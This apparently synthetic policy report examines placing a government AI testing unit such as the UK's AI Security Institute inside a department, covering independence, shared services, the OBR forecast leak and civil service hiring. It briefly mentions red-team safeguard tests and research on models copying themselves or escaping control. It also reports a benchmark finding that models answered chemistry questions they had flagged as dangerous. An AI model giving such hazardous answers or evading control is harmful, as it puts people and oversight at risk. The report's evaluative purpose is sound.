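# Placing a Government AI Safety Unit Inside a Large Department: Benefits, Risks and Administrative Arrangements

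## What an AI testing unit does and where governments have placed one

An AI testing unit is a government team of scientists and engineers who examine the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and report what they can do and how they might cause harm. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British unit was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries.

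Most of these units are embedded units, meaning they legally belong to a ministry, or to a body inside one, and have no separate legal existence. The ministry, called the host department, funds the unit, and its minister answers for what the unit does.

### The work

The core task of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is to test leading models before companies release them (pre-deployment testing) and again afterwards. It has more than 100 technical staff, who study topics including cyber attacks, the strength of models' safeguards, the use of AI to sway people's views, and the ability of models to copy themselves or escape human control.

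In a capability test, staff set the model a task and record whether it finishes. Testers can conveniently grade cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need for each one. According to AISI's results of May 2026, the length of task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The minister for AI reported the figure to Parliament in September, in a statement on recent incidents with AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). In a safeguard test, staff try to get past the refusals and filters that the company has built in. An uplift test measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, such as whether a novice gets further towards making a dangerous chemical with the model than without it.

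One American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*, October 2026). Each question has innocent and harmful uses, and Scale keeps the set private so that developers cannot train their models on it. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. This last result is probably the most useful to a government, because a company can change when its model refuses far more easily than it can remove knowledge from the model.

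CAISI's remit covers a narrower range of harms than AISI's but more geopolitical work. Its tasks, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assessments of rival countries' systems. NIST announced that the unit evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The unit didn't need permission because the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run it.

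Testing leads into research on better tests and safeguards. AISI has more than £15 million to grant to outside researchers. It also publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri report is used by several other national institutes and by evaluators in the United States. CAISI works more through written guidance. On 24 November 2026 it opened NIST's draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

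Both units advise rather than regulate. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one. When a question in Parliament two years later raised the possibility of binding regulatory functions, the government did not offer them. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. AISI therefore exerts its influence through officials and ministers. In October 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out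 long tasks with little supervision.

AISI and CAISI have also run a joint testing exercise, and both belong to an international network of similar units that publishes agreed practices for measuring AI systems. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI the further job of representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is more a diplomatic task than a scientific one.

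### Access by agreement

AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements and cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model. The British arrangement grew out of a pledge that leading AI companies made to the Prime Minister in 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could make it compulsory. They also show how weak a pledge can be with an example from September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access only after 17 days.

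CAISI's agreements are more formal. Its partnership with Scale is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard American contract under which a federal laboratory and a private partner do research together. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Companies can still decline to sign such agreements. An embedded unit has no legal existence of its own and cannot be a party to a contract, so its host has to sign, which is one reason the choice of host is important.

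### Five possible homes

The arrangement closest to ministers is a directorate, an ordinary division of a ministry under a senior official. The ministry employs the staff as civil servants and signs the contracts. A minister can merge or close a directorate by internal decision, and a prime minister can move it to a different ministry. AISI is a directorate. It has a chair and a vice-chair, as a separate organisation would, and describes itself as a startup inside government, but it has no basis in an act of Parliament. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office news release, announced the move in a single sentence.

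A government can also place the unit one step further out, in a technical agency within a ministry. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory within the Commerce Department. NIST employs the staff and signs the research agreements. Only Congress could abolish NIST, because it is established by statute, but that protection does not extend to every team within the agency. In 2025, the Commerce Secretary changed CAISI's name and list of tasks with a press statement.

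An executive agency is a part of a ministry with its own chief executive, budget and annual accounts. A published agreement, called a framework document, sets out what the agency and the ministry may each decide. The agency's staff are still civil servants. The chief executive signs contracts under authority delegated by the ministry, and the minister remains the legal party to them. Ministers can close an executive agency without a vote in the legislature. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists among AISI's partners, is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence.

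The legislature creates a statutory arm's-length body as a separate legal person, which ministers fund and oversee but don't run from day to day. The body employs its own staff, often outside civil service pay rules, and signs contracts in its own name. Closing it normally takes further legislation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, is one example. Ministers still have considerable power over such a body because they usually appoint its board and set its budget.

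The arrangement furthest from the department is a university or research institute that does the work under contract. It employs its own staff and signs its own agreements with companies. The government cannot close it but can let the contract lapse, which may end the testing team's work. The American version is the federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that a university or non-profit body runs for a sponsoring department. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, has proposed one for AI under the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. It argues that no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth.

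### What "independence" can mean

People often call these units independent without saying from whom, and the word has at least four meanings here. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described CAISI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department" directly before stating that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

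The plainest kind of independence is freedom from ministers' daily direction. A unit has it if no minister or political adviser can tell its staff to drop one test, start another or hold back a report.

Independence from the host's policy aims is harder to secure, because it can be missing even when nobody interferes. A ministry charged with promoting an industry will tend to value work that helps that industry. When CAISI's chief of staff presented the unit's focus areas in March 2026, the first on the list was support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" (NIST, 2026). AISI's new host also leads on AI adoption across the civil service. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). That taskforce exists to drive the government's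 AI strategy for growth and public services as a whole.

A testing unit is independent of the companies it tests if a developer cannot influence its findings by giving or withholding something the unit needs. In the British institute's 2023 founding document, ministers said they wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". They also accepted that the institute's research would depend on access to the companies' systems, and thanked companies that had offered to lend it staff.

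Scientific judgement is the freedom to choose a method, decide what counts as success, interpret the result and report it with the uncertainty the data justify. Someone else can choose the subject without limiting that freedom. For example, the government chose chemistry as the field for DualChem, and specialists wrote and reviewed the questions.

A unit can have any of these without the others. A university laboratory that lives on grants from AI developers is independent of ministers but depends on the companies. A statutory body may take no daily orders from anyone, yet be required by its founding act to promote the industry it examines. A directorate, which has no formal protection, can still have wide scientific freedom if its ministers habitually leave methods and findings alone, though later ministers may not. Technical independence covers most of what a testing unit needs in order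 to be believed: freedom to choose tests, reach findings and report them without direction from ministers or the companies. It does not cover the influence of the host's policy aims, which operates through budgets and priorities and seldom requires a direct order.

### How the two units began

AISI started as a taskforce. In April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines from inside the business ministry in 2020. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair. In November 2023 ministers turned the research team into a permanent institute and left the taskforce's other work, on public sector uses of AI and on national AI capability, with policy officials in DSIT. This gave the institute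 a purely technical task but no separate legal form.

The American unit had a slower start and less money. President Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023 and placed it in NIST, which already wrote voluntary technical standards with industry. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison of the early institutes by the European think tank CFG, the US institute's leadership was in place by February 2024 and its funding for 2024–25 was $10 million. The Trump administration changed the unit's tasks in 2025 but kept it in NIST.

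### Where the units sit

The AI Security Institute's official GOV.UK entry (AI Security Institute) places it in the Cabinet Office, but AISI's own website is unreliable on this point. The page for a letter that its directors sent to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) still named DSIT as the host, four months after the government announced that ministry's break-up. Only the British and American rows in the table describe late 2026. The other eight describe 2024 or 2025, and some of those units may have moved since.

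| Country or region | Unit | Host | Kind of home | Date of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Part of a ministry | Late 2026 (Cabinet Office) |
| US | CAISI, now CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Unit in a technical agency | November 2026 (NIST) |
| EU | AI Office | European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy (DG Connect) | Part of the equivalent of a ministry | 2024 (CFG) |
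| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Part of a ministry | Launch, November 2024 |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Part of a ministry | Announcement, November 2025 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit in a technical agency | 2024 (CFG) |
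| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit in a state-funded research institute | Launch, November 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Infocomm Media Development Authority, as parent body | University centre with state funding | 2024 (CFG) |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Ministry programme with partner institutes | Announcement, January 2025 |
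| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Network of existing bodies | Launch, January 2025 |

On those dates, none of the ten was a statutory body created to test AI. Some hosts, such as Japan's promotion agency, are legally separate from their ministry, but the testing unit relies on its host's legal status and has none of its own. Unlike the others, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, as well as evaluating models.

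## Legal, finance, purchasing and IT services shared with the department

An embedded unit gets much of what it needs to operate from its host department, including the power to sign contracts, lawyers, spending authority, computers, offices and security checks, and it must follow the host's rules when using them. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), a statutory body with 55 staff that produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, is a useful comparison. It is a legal entity in its own right but buys many services from the Treasury, the finance ministry that sponsors it, so its experience helps to distinguish the effects of being embedded from the effects of being small.

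### Contracts and lawyers

British government departments sign contracts on behalf of the Crown, usually in their minister's name, so AISI's agreements with AI companies are its department's agreements. AISI therefore does not have to persuade companies, as any new organisation would, that it can keep secrets and pay for harm it causes. However, the testing team and the rest of the department are legally a single party, so a company that wants to keep its test results from the department's policy officials has to write that restriction into the agreement.

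AISI also hires staff through DSIT. *People Adviser*, AISI's December 2025 advertisement for an HR adviser, listed DSIT as the employer and the holder of the licence to sponsor foreign workers' visas. DSIT could use the licence only for certain jobs, and this was not one of them. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, however, AISI offers to sponsor visas for technical recruits and to hire people of almost any nationality.

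A unit inside a department can also use the department's lawyers. The Government Legal Department supplies most ministries with specialists in purchasing, employment and data protection law, and a unit of 200 people could hardly afford to hire one of each. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) shows no legal or consultancy costs in 2024–25 and £23,000 in the following year. A testing unit probably needs far more advice than that because it negotiates with large companies. However, the lawyers' client is the department, so if AISI's scientists wanted to publish a finding and senior officials did not, the lawyers would be advising the officials. Testing agreements may also take longer than ordinary contracts, because few ministries have bargained for access to an unreleased AI model.

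### Spending and the purchase of computing power

The host's accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for how the organisation spends public money, including all of AISI's spending. Markson (2026), in *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency*, reported that Cat Little would remain the Cabinet Office's accounting officer after the July reorganisation.

The arrangement spares AISI much paperwork. The OBR must have its own accounting officer, publish annual accounts and pay an external auditor. When its chair resigned in December 2025, one of the two remaining committee members had to take over as interim accounting officer while also helping to run the forecasts. If AISI lost its director, the Cabinet Office would still have an accounting officer. But separation gave the OBR only limited financial freedom. The Treasury's accounting officer designates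 the OBR's, and the Treasury delegates part of its own budget to the OBR, an amount it has fixed at £6.37 million a year until 2027–28.

A unit that uses a host department's money needs approval in advance to spend it. An accounting officer passes spending authority down through the ministry in limited amounts, and a purchase above a unit's limit has to go back up for a decision. This process is poorly suited to buying computing power, because officials approve spending against a plan they agreed months before, while a testing team may need a large number of processors for a few weeks when a company offers early access to a model.

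AISI evidently expects problems with shared services. In early 2026 it advertised for someone to run its operations (*Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*). The duties included securing "buildings, compute, software approvals" and managing the relationships across government that these require. AISI wanted a leader who would "personally unblock a stuck procurement". This wording suggests that purchases sometimes stall, but a job advertisement is weak evidence of how often or for how long.

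Leaving the ministry would not by itself free the unit from procurement law, which covers most statutory bodies as well as ministries. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency would also be covered if Parliament had not exempted it.

### Computers, offices and security checks

A host department's network gives a small unit protection that it would struggle to build itself. For example, according to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026), the Treasury configures its Microsoft systems to a standard that Microsoft wrote with the government's digital and security bodies. Treasury staff manage who can open each file and log changes to permissions. The OBR moved its IT onto the Treasury's network in December 2023 because the Treasury's set-up suited it better than its earlier agreements with other departments. Its files are in a separate segment of the network. A separate body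 can therefore have the same protection as an embedded one, but it has to pay for it. The OBR spent £326,000 on IT in 2025–26.

The department's software arrangements suit a testing unit poorly. Departments standardise their computers so that a small support team can keep thousands of them safe. AI researchers constantly install new tools, and some of their work involves deliberately provoking a model into dangerous behaviour. Someone must approve each unusual program, so the deputy director's duties include software approvals as well as buildings and computing power.

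Office space causes fewer problems. AISI's staff work in a central London office or in government offices in six other cities, which the unit does not have to find or furnish. In return, staff follow the department's attendance rule, which under DSIT was to spend 40–60% of working time in the office. The OBR rents from the Government Property Agency, which manages offices for many public bodies, and pays a share of the Ministry of Justice's contracts for security and maintenance in the same building. The OBR has little control over its tenancy. The agency planned to give up the building in December 2026, but told its tenants in 2024 that they would stay until 2028.

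Security vetting is also a central service. Two common levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the most demanding level, usually requires ten. Not every job at AISI needs vetting, but these rules exclude many foreign researchers from the jobs that do. The rules would also apply to a separate body whose staff handled the same secrets. Waiting for clearance further reduces the number of eligible candidates. For its operations post, AISI would consider only candidates who already held an active Security Check or higher, which ruled out almost everyone who had never worked in or near government.

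### Records and freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds. AISI is part of a department, so the department receives the request, searches for the documents and decides what to release. The department also stores the unit's records and eventually passes the important ones to the National Archives. AISI therefore does not need to employ its own specialists for this work, in which mistakes can lead to a tribunal. The OBR is a separate authority and has its own freedom of information unit, which answered a request in 2018 (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2018).

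Embedding a unit in a ministry changes whose opinion is needed to withhold some information. An authority may withhold information if release would harm "the effective conduct of public affairs", but only if a "qualified person" reasonably thinks so. In a ministry this person is a minister, while in many separate bodies it is a senior officer whom a minister has authorised. A journalist who asks for AISI's internal discussion of a test may therefore be refused because of a minister's opinion, even if AISI's scientists were willing to release it.

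### AISI's own operations teams

AISI has its own staff who act as intermediaries between its researchers and the department's services. By spring 2026 it had about 250 staff and a Talent and Operations directorate that covered recruitment, HR, finance, day-to-day operations, internal projects and security engineering. The directorate's head sits on AISI's executive committee.

AISI's People team is a "single front door" for HR. A manager with a question about a contract or a poor performer goes to a colleague inside AISI, who makes or obtains the decision. DSIT's HR department gave expert support. Records were kept in systems from UK Shared Business Services (UKSBS), which provides HR and finance services to several public bodies. The Government Recruitment Service handled criminal record checks on new staff. One appointment could involve all four organisations, but the manager dealt only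 with AISI's People team. The exceptions that let AISI hire quickly and pay more are separate from these arrangements.

The operations staff have also built a ticketing system, live finance dashboards, an application for gathering feedback on staff and a chatbot that answers questions about internal rules. In 2026 AISI was adding a team to fix internal processes in projects of four to eight weeks. Engineers on its Workplace Technology team handle the technical side of that work.

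AISI plainly found the department's standard services insufficient. The advertisement for the operations post describes the gap the successful candidate would fill, dealing with "Treasury processes and central HR frameworks" in the morning and discussing AI tools with research engineers in the afternoon. Combining the department's services with AISI's own support teams is sensible, but it weakens the argument that embedding saves money on administration, because AISI pays for a second set of HR, finance and technology staff largely to make the department's services usable. These teams can make approvals easier to obtain, but the department keeps the power to approve, so they cannot raise their own spending limit or sign a contract in AISI's name.

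### The body that ran its own website

The OBR shows what can happen when a small public body runs its own technical service. On 26 November 2025, thousands of people downloaded its forecast before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had finished the Budget speech it was meant to accompany. In the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *OBR* (2025), a Liberal Democrat spokesperson pointed out that the website was the only IT service the OBR still managed locally, outside the government's network.

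The reason was independence. Critics had long doubted that the OBR was really separate from the Treasury. A Policy@Manchester article (2013) described it as "integrated almost seamlessly with the Treasury apparatus". In the 2026 annual report, the OBR's non-executive members recalled that the founders considered a separate website important for both showing and securing its independence.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, investigated the failure and published its findings in *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026). It found no sign of a hostile attack or a deliberate leak. The website used WordPress, a common publishing program, with an add-on called Download Monitor that can hide a file's real address until a set time. At some point somebody had switched on an option called "Redirect to file", which let readers open documents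 in their browser but also exposed the real address and left the folder of files open to anyone on the internet.

The BBC (2025) reported that the addresses were easy to guess because each one contained the forecast's title and date in the same pattern. Somebody had been trying the right address since the previous afternoon. Of 534 failed requests before the file existed, 520 appeared to come from the same automated program, which tried every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time. At about 11:30, a web developer began to upload documents to what everyone involved believed was a private draft area. The first full download came at 11:35, and Reuters was publishing figures from the forecast by 11:41, 53 minutes before the Chancellor began to speak at 12:34.

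The OBR then had trouble taking the file down. Staff heard about the leak from a journalist at 11:43, and by the time they tried to remove the document ten minutes later, heavy traffic had overloaded the site. They turned on password protection at 12:00, but people could still download the file, probably because Cloudflare, a company that stores copies of web pages around the world to speed up delivery, was still supplying its own copies. Only a direct customer of Cloudflare could have deleted those copies at once. The OBR's contract was with WP Engine, the American company that hosted the site and held the contract with Cloudflare. A few downloads succeeded as late as 16:16.

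The same chain of contracts hid the scale of the leak. The OBR's first investigation found only 43 early downloads because the OBR did not own the fuller logs and had to ask its supplier for them. With those logs, the NCSC found at least 24,701. It also found 16 early requests for the previous forecast, from March 2025. Nobody could check older forecasts because no logs for them survived. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

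The NCSC considered four ways to prevent a repeat. It judged that changing the settings or the add-on would leave too much risk, since a single wrong setting could expose the next forecast. Commercial storage, a new website or a custom publishing system would need more IT staff, and the OBR had no dedicated IT function. The NCSC recommended GOV.UK, the government's shared website, which has built-in timed publication and a central team to maintain it. It also advised every department and arm's-length body to check whether it published market-sensitive information anywhere else. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on GOV.UK for the OBR. The OBR's later *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site.

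The OBR's small size was only part of the cause, although its first investigation called the event "an object lesson in the challenges faced by small organisations" (quoted in Guido Fawkes, 2025). Its budget had grown by 45% since 2021–22, and ministers noted that it was free to spend the money as it chose. The OBR had kept the part of its IT that failed separate for the sake of appearances, although it had already moved the rest to the Treasury's network.

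Confidential information can still leak from a unit inside a ministry. Two weeks before the Budget, the *Financial Times* reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. A Cabinet Office inquiry interviewed more than sixty staff, ministers and advisers and did not find the source. Shared IT systems protect a document from being exposed by a badly configured website, but they do not reduce the number of people in the building who have read it.

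The Treasury says that publishing the forecast on GOV.UK should not reduce the OBR's independence, partly because the Treasury already knows the contents before publication. That is reasonable for forecasts, since the OBR sends the Treasury several drafts before each Budget. If a testing unit's host did not normally see findings in advance, the unit's own staff would need to control the publishing account and the time of release.

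### The OneGov Delivery Agency

A unit can use a department's services without being inside it, although people who favour embedding sometimes argue otherwise. The OBR buys HR, finance, accounting, purchasing and payroll from the Treasury because that costs less than employing its own staff. Many other separate bodies are due to do something similar. According to the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026), 100 arm's-length bodies had committed to join shared services, with funding and a timetable in place, and 16 departments intended to join.

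In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced the OneGov Delivery Agency, which is to manage the Government Recruitment Service, pensions, shared services, the government car service and security vetting "at arm's length". Clive Maxwell, previously second permanent secretary at the energy department, leads it. By August, UKSBS's *Cabinet Office leaders visit Stockton and Swindon* was describing it as a new arm's-length body of the Cabinet Office.

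Under this plan, AISI will get its recruitment checks, pensions and vetting from an organisation its managers do not control, much as a separate body would. The Cabinet Office is itself a customer, and in August it was still preparing to move its HR and finance work to UKSBS and a shared system called Neo. AISI's HR staff used UKSBS systems under DSIT, so the unit may keep the same supplier despite changing ministries.

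OneGov's announced list of services does not include legal capacity, the accounting officer's approval, lawyers or freedom of information. An embedded unit still gets these from its host, which is the real administrative difference between it and a separate unit. The government has not yet shown that OneGov will give small bodies the same terms or attention as large ministries. A testing unit with a few hundred staff would be a very small customer in a system that affected 470,000 civil servants in October 2025.

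A shared service can also fail all its users at once. Capita, an outsourcing company, took over the administration of civil service pensions on 1 December 2025. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the service had "fallen far short of the required standard" (Parallel Parliament, *Pension Schemes Debate*, 2026). *Civil service pension crisis* (Markson, 2026) reports that by late July the scheme was still in crisis and the Cabinet Office had brought in the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to oversee repairs. Pension administration is one of the services that OneGov takes on. The OBR's legal separation did not protect its staff, who belong to the same pension schemes as AISI's.

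The choice of supplier may have little to do with users' needs. Capita also won a contract in March 2026 to provide HR, payroll, finance, purchasing and other services to four large departments with about 250,000 staff. The Cabinet Office said the work was outsourced partly because of limits on civil service numbers, as doing it all in-house would have taken more than 1,600 extra staff (Markson (2026), in *Shared services*).

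### What a 200-person unit would spend on its own

The table gives a rough estimate of what separation would cost. It multiplies the non-staff corporate costs in the OBR's 2025–26 accounts by 200/55, assuming that they rise in proportion to staff numbers. It excludes £91,000 for training, travel and staff support, which a unit would need wherever it sat.

| Cost | OBR, 55 staff (£000) | Scaled to 200 staff (£000) |
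|---|---|---|
| Offices, including the cost of the lease | 397 | 1,444 |
| IT | 326 | 1,185 |
| Subscriptions, printing and office services | 159 | 578 |
| External audit | 30 | 109 |
| Legal, consultancy and bank charges | 24 | 87 |
| **Total** | **936** | **3,404** |

The OBR spent £5.99 million in total, so these costs were 15.6% of its budget, the same share as in the previous year. At the same spending per head, a 200-person unit would have a budget of £21.8 million and spend £3.4 million of it on these items.

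This leaves out the unit's own corporate staff. The OBR's staff cost an average of about £81,000 each, including pensions and national insurance but excluding the committee members who lead it. If 20 of the 200 staff, an assumed figure, worked in HR, finance, purchasing, IT and communications, they would cost £1.6 million at that rate and bring the corporate total to £5.0 million, or 23% of the budget. This is probably too high, because corporate staff tend to earn less than economists and the OBR's figures already include some payments to the Treasury for work that the 20 would do themselves.

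An AI testing unit would also buy far more computing power than a forecasting office. If it spent another £30 million a year on computing, its budget would be £51.8 million. Corporate costs would stay the same in pounds but fall to between 7% and 10% of the total.

Embedding would save only a small part of this money. Offices and IT make up 77% of the OBR's costs in the table, and an embedded unit needs these too, even if its host pays for them. AISI's experience shows that an embedded unit may also still want its own operations staff. The costs most closely tied to separate status are audit, legal advice and banking, which together came to £54,000, or 0.9% of the OBR's budget. A separate unit would also have to pay for a board and spend senior staff time on accounts and formal reporting. For a body that can buy shared services, the running costs of independence are modest. The larger burden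 is likely to come at the start, when a new body has to arrange all these services before its scientists can start testing.

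## Hiring and paying technical staff under civil service rules

AISI's researchers are civil servants employed by the department that houses the unit. According to the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026), each department plans and hires its own workforce, while the Cabinet Office oversees the whole civil service and the Treasury sets budgets. AISI therefore recruits under rules that have to work for an organisation of 555,000 people. AI companies hire faster and pay far more than those rules normally allow, so AISI has needed one special arrangement to hire faster and another to pay more.

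### What AISI is competing with

The law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The *Recruitment Principles* (2018) of the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, set out the procedure. The department forms a panel of at least two people, and the chair approves the job description, salary and timetable before the advertisement appears. The panel assesses every candidate against the same published criteria and ranks those who are good enough to appoint. The department must offer the job to whoever came first. If it wants to pay that person over 20% more than the advertised salary, it has to ask the Commission. The procedure makes it hard for ministers and managers to give jobs to friends, but it takes time.

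Across 17 large departments, the median time to hire between April and June 2024 ranged from 25 to 69 days, according to *Civil Servants*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Gould, 2024). AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to a week between applying and starting work. That figure probably describes the quickest hires, since anyone with a job has to give notice, but a researcher who already has a company offer is unlikely to wait two months for a government panel.

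The gap in pay is harder to close. An undated London advertisement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, another Anthropic advertisement for London, copied on the job site Built In, gives a range of £260,000 to £630,000. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000. The lowest Anthropic salary is 72% higher than that maximum, and the highest is more than four times as much.

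AISI pays very well by government standards. Its first job advertisements, in November 2023, offered salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack. The top of the range has since risen by only £10,000.

AISI has nevertheless recruited people from OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report. They presumably came for the work, including early access to models and a chance to influence government. A unit that relies on such motives has to keep the work interesting and keep ministers listening. It will also attract people who have already made money more easily than people with a mortgage and no savings.

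### How class approvals work

Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from the usual requirement for open competition. It may do so if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if an exemption would let the civil service join a wider employment scheme. The Commission can define an exemption by "descriptions of appointments" as well as by naming particular posts, so it can exempt a whole type of job at once.

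The Civil Service Commission has written ten standing exceptions, covering cases such as temporary appointments, secondments and people with highly specialist skills. Departments can use several of them for most jobs without prior approval. The Commission's *Exceptions Forms* page lists the cases that do need approval, which include any contract of more than two years and any appointment at or above the grade of director. Approval is also needed for anyone who earns as much as a director, whatever their grade. That threshold was £88,000 in 2018 and has risen since. AISI pays its senior engineers this much, so an engineer who manages nobody can need the same approval as a director in charge of a large policy team.

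Without a special arrangement, AISI would have had to write a business case for each of these people and wait for the Civil Service Commission to decide. In its annual report for 2024–25, the Commission recorded 461 requests of all kinds. It approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and rejected 8 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The main difficulty for AISI would therefore probably have been delay rather than refusal.

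AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what followed. DSIT, as the employer, submitted a business case arguing mainly that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission and AISI then piloted class approvals, which give a department advance permission to fill a defined type of post without open competition.

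Under a class approval, the department and the Commission first agree on the type of role, the number of appointments and how candidates will be assessed. AISI had to put each candidate through several technical and behavioural interviews. Within these limits, the department can appoint people without first submitting their names to the Commission, and it reports the appointments afterwards. Every six months, the Commission publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of appointees at or above the director threshold. The Commission monitored AISI's reports during the pilot and then raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make.

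The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments across government for April to September 2025, including some that departments reported in October. Of these, 15 are at AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. All 15 are temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18 are secondments, in which an outside employer lends a member of staff to government. The competition regulator, for example, borrowed 12 lawyers. AISI was therefore the only programme on the list that used the procedure to hire its own senior staff from the open market.

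The Commission had relaxed its rules for a government priority before. In 2017 it let departments hire Brexit experts without open competition for up to three years, on as much as £142,000. Foster (2017) reported the change in *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps*, describing it as a temporary measure to reduce the use of consultants. The Commission now uses class approvals more widely. It issued ten in 2024–25, including one for digital specialists on secondment and one that lets Australians work in Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years. It says it has also extended the approach it piloted with AISI to other organisations.

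The Commission is describing its own success and gives no figure for how much faster AISI now hires. AISI's selection process is still fairly long. According to its careers page, a technical candidate submits a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills assessments, and has two to four interviews, including one with the unit's leaders. All this would be difficult to do in a week. The class approval removes the business case and the formal competition, leaving the assessment that any careful employer would do.

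### The price of hiring by exception

A temporary appointment by exception can last up to two years, and a department needs the Commission's approval to extend it. Only staff in the two most junior administrative grades can become permanent without a new competition, so a senior researcher who wants a permanent post has to apply for it against outside candidates. Most of the 15 contracts on the 2025 list will end in 2027 unless the Commission extends them. In 2024–25 it received 49 requests to extend appointments at this level and refused two, so extension is likely, but a researcher planning a three-year project may reasonably want more certainty.

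The rules also make it harder for staff hired by exception to return. A department may rehire a former civil servant within five years without a competition only if that person was originally hired through an open competition. A scientist who joins AISI by exception, leaves for a company and then wants to return needs another exception, which the Commission must approve if less than a year has passed since the first.

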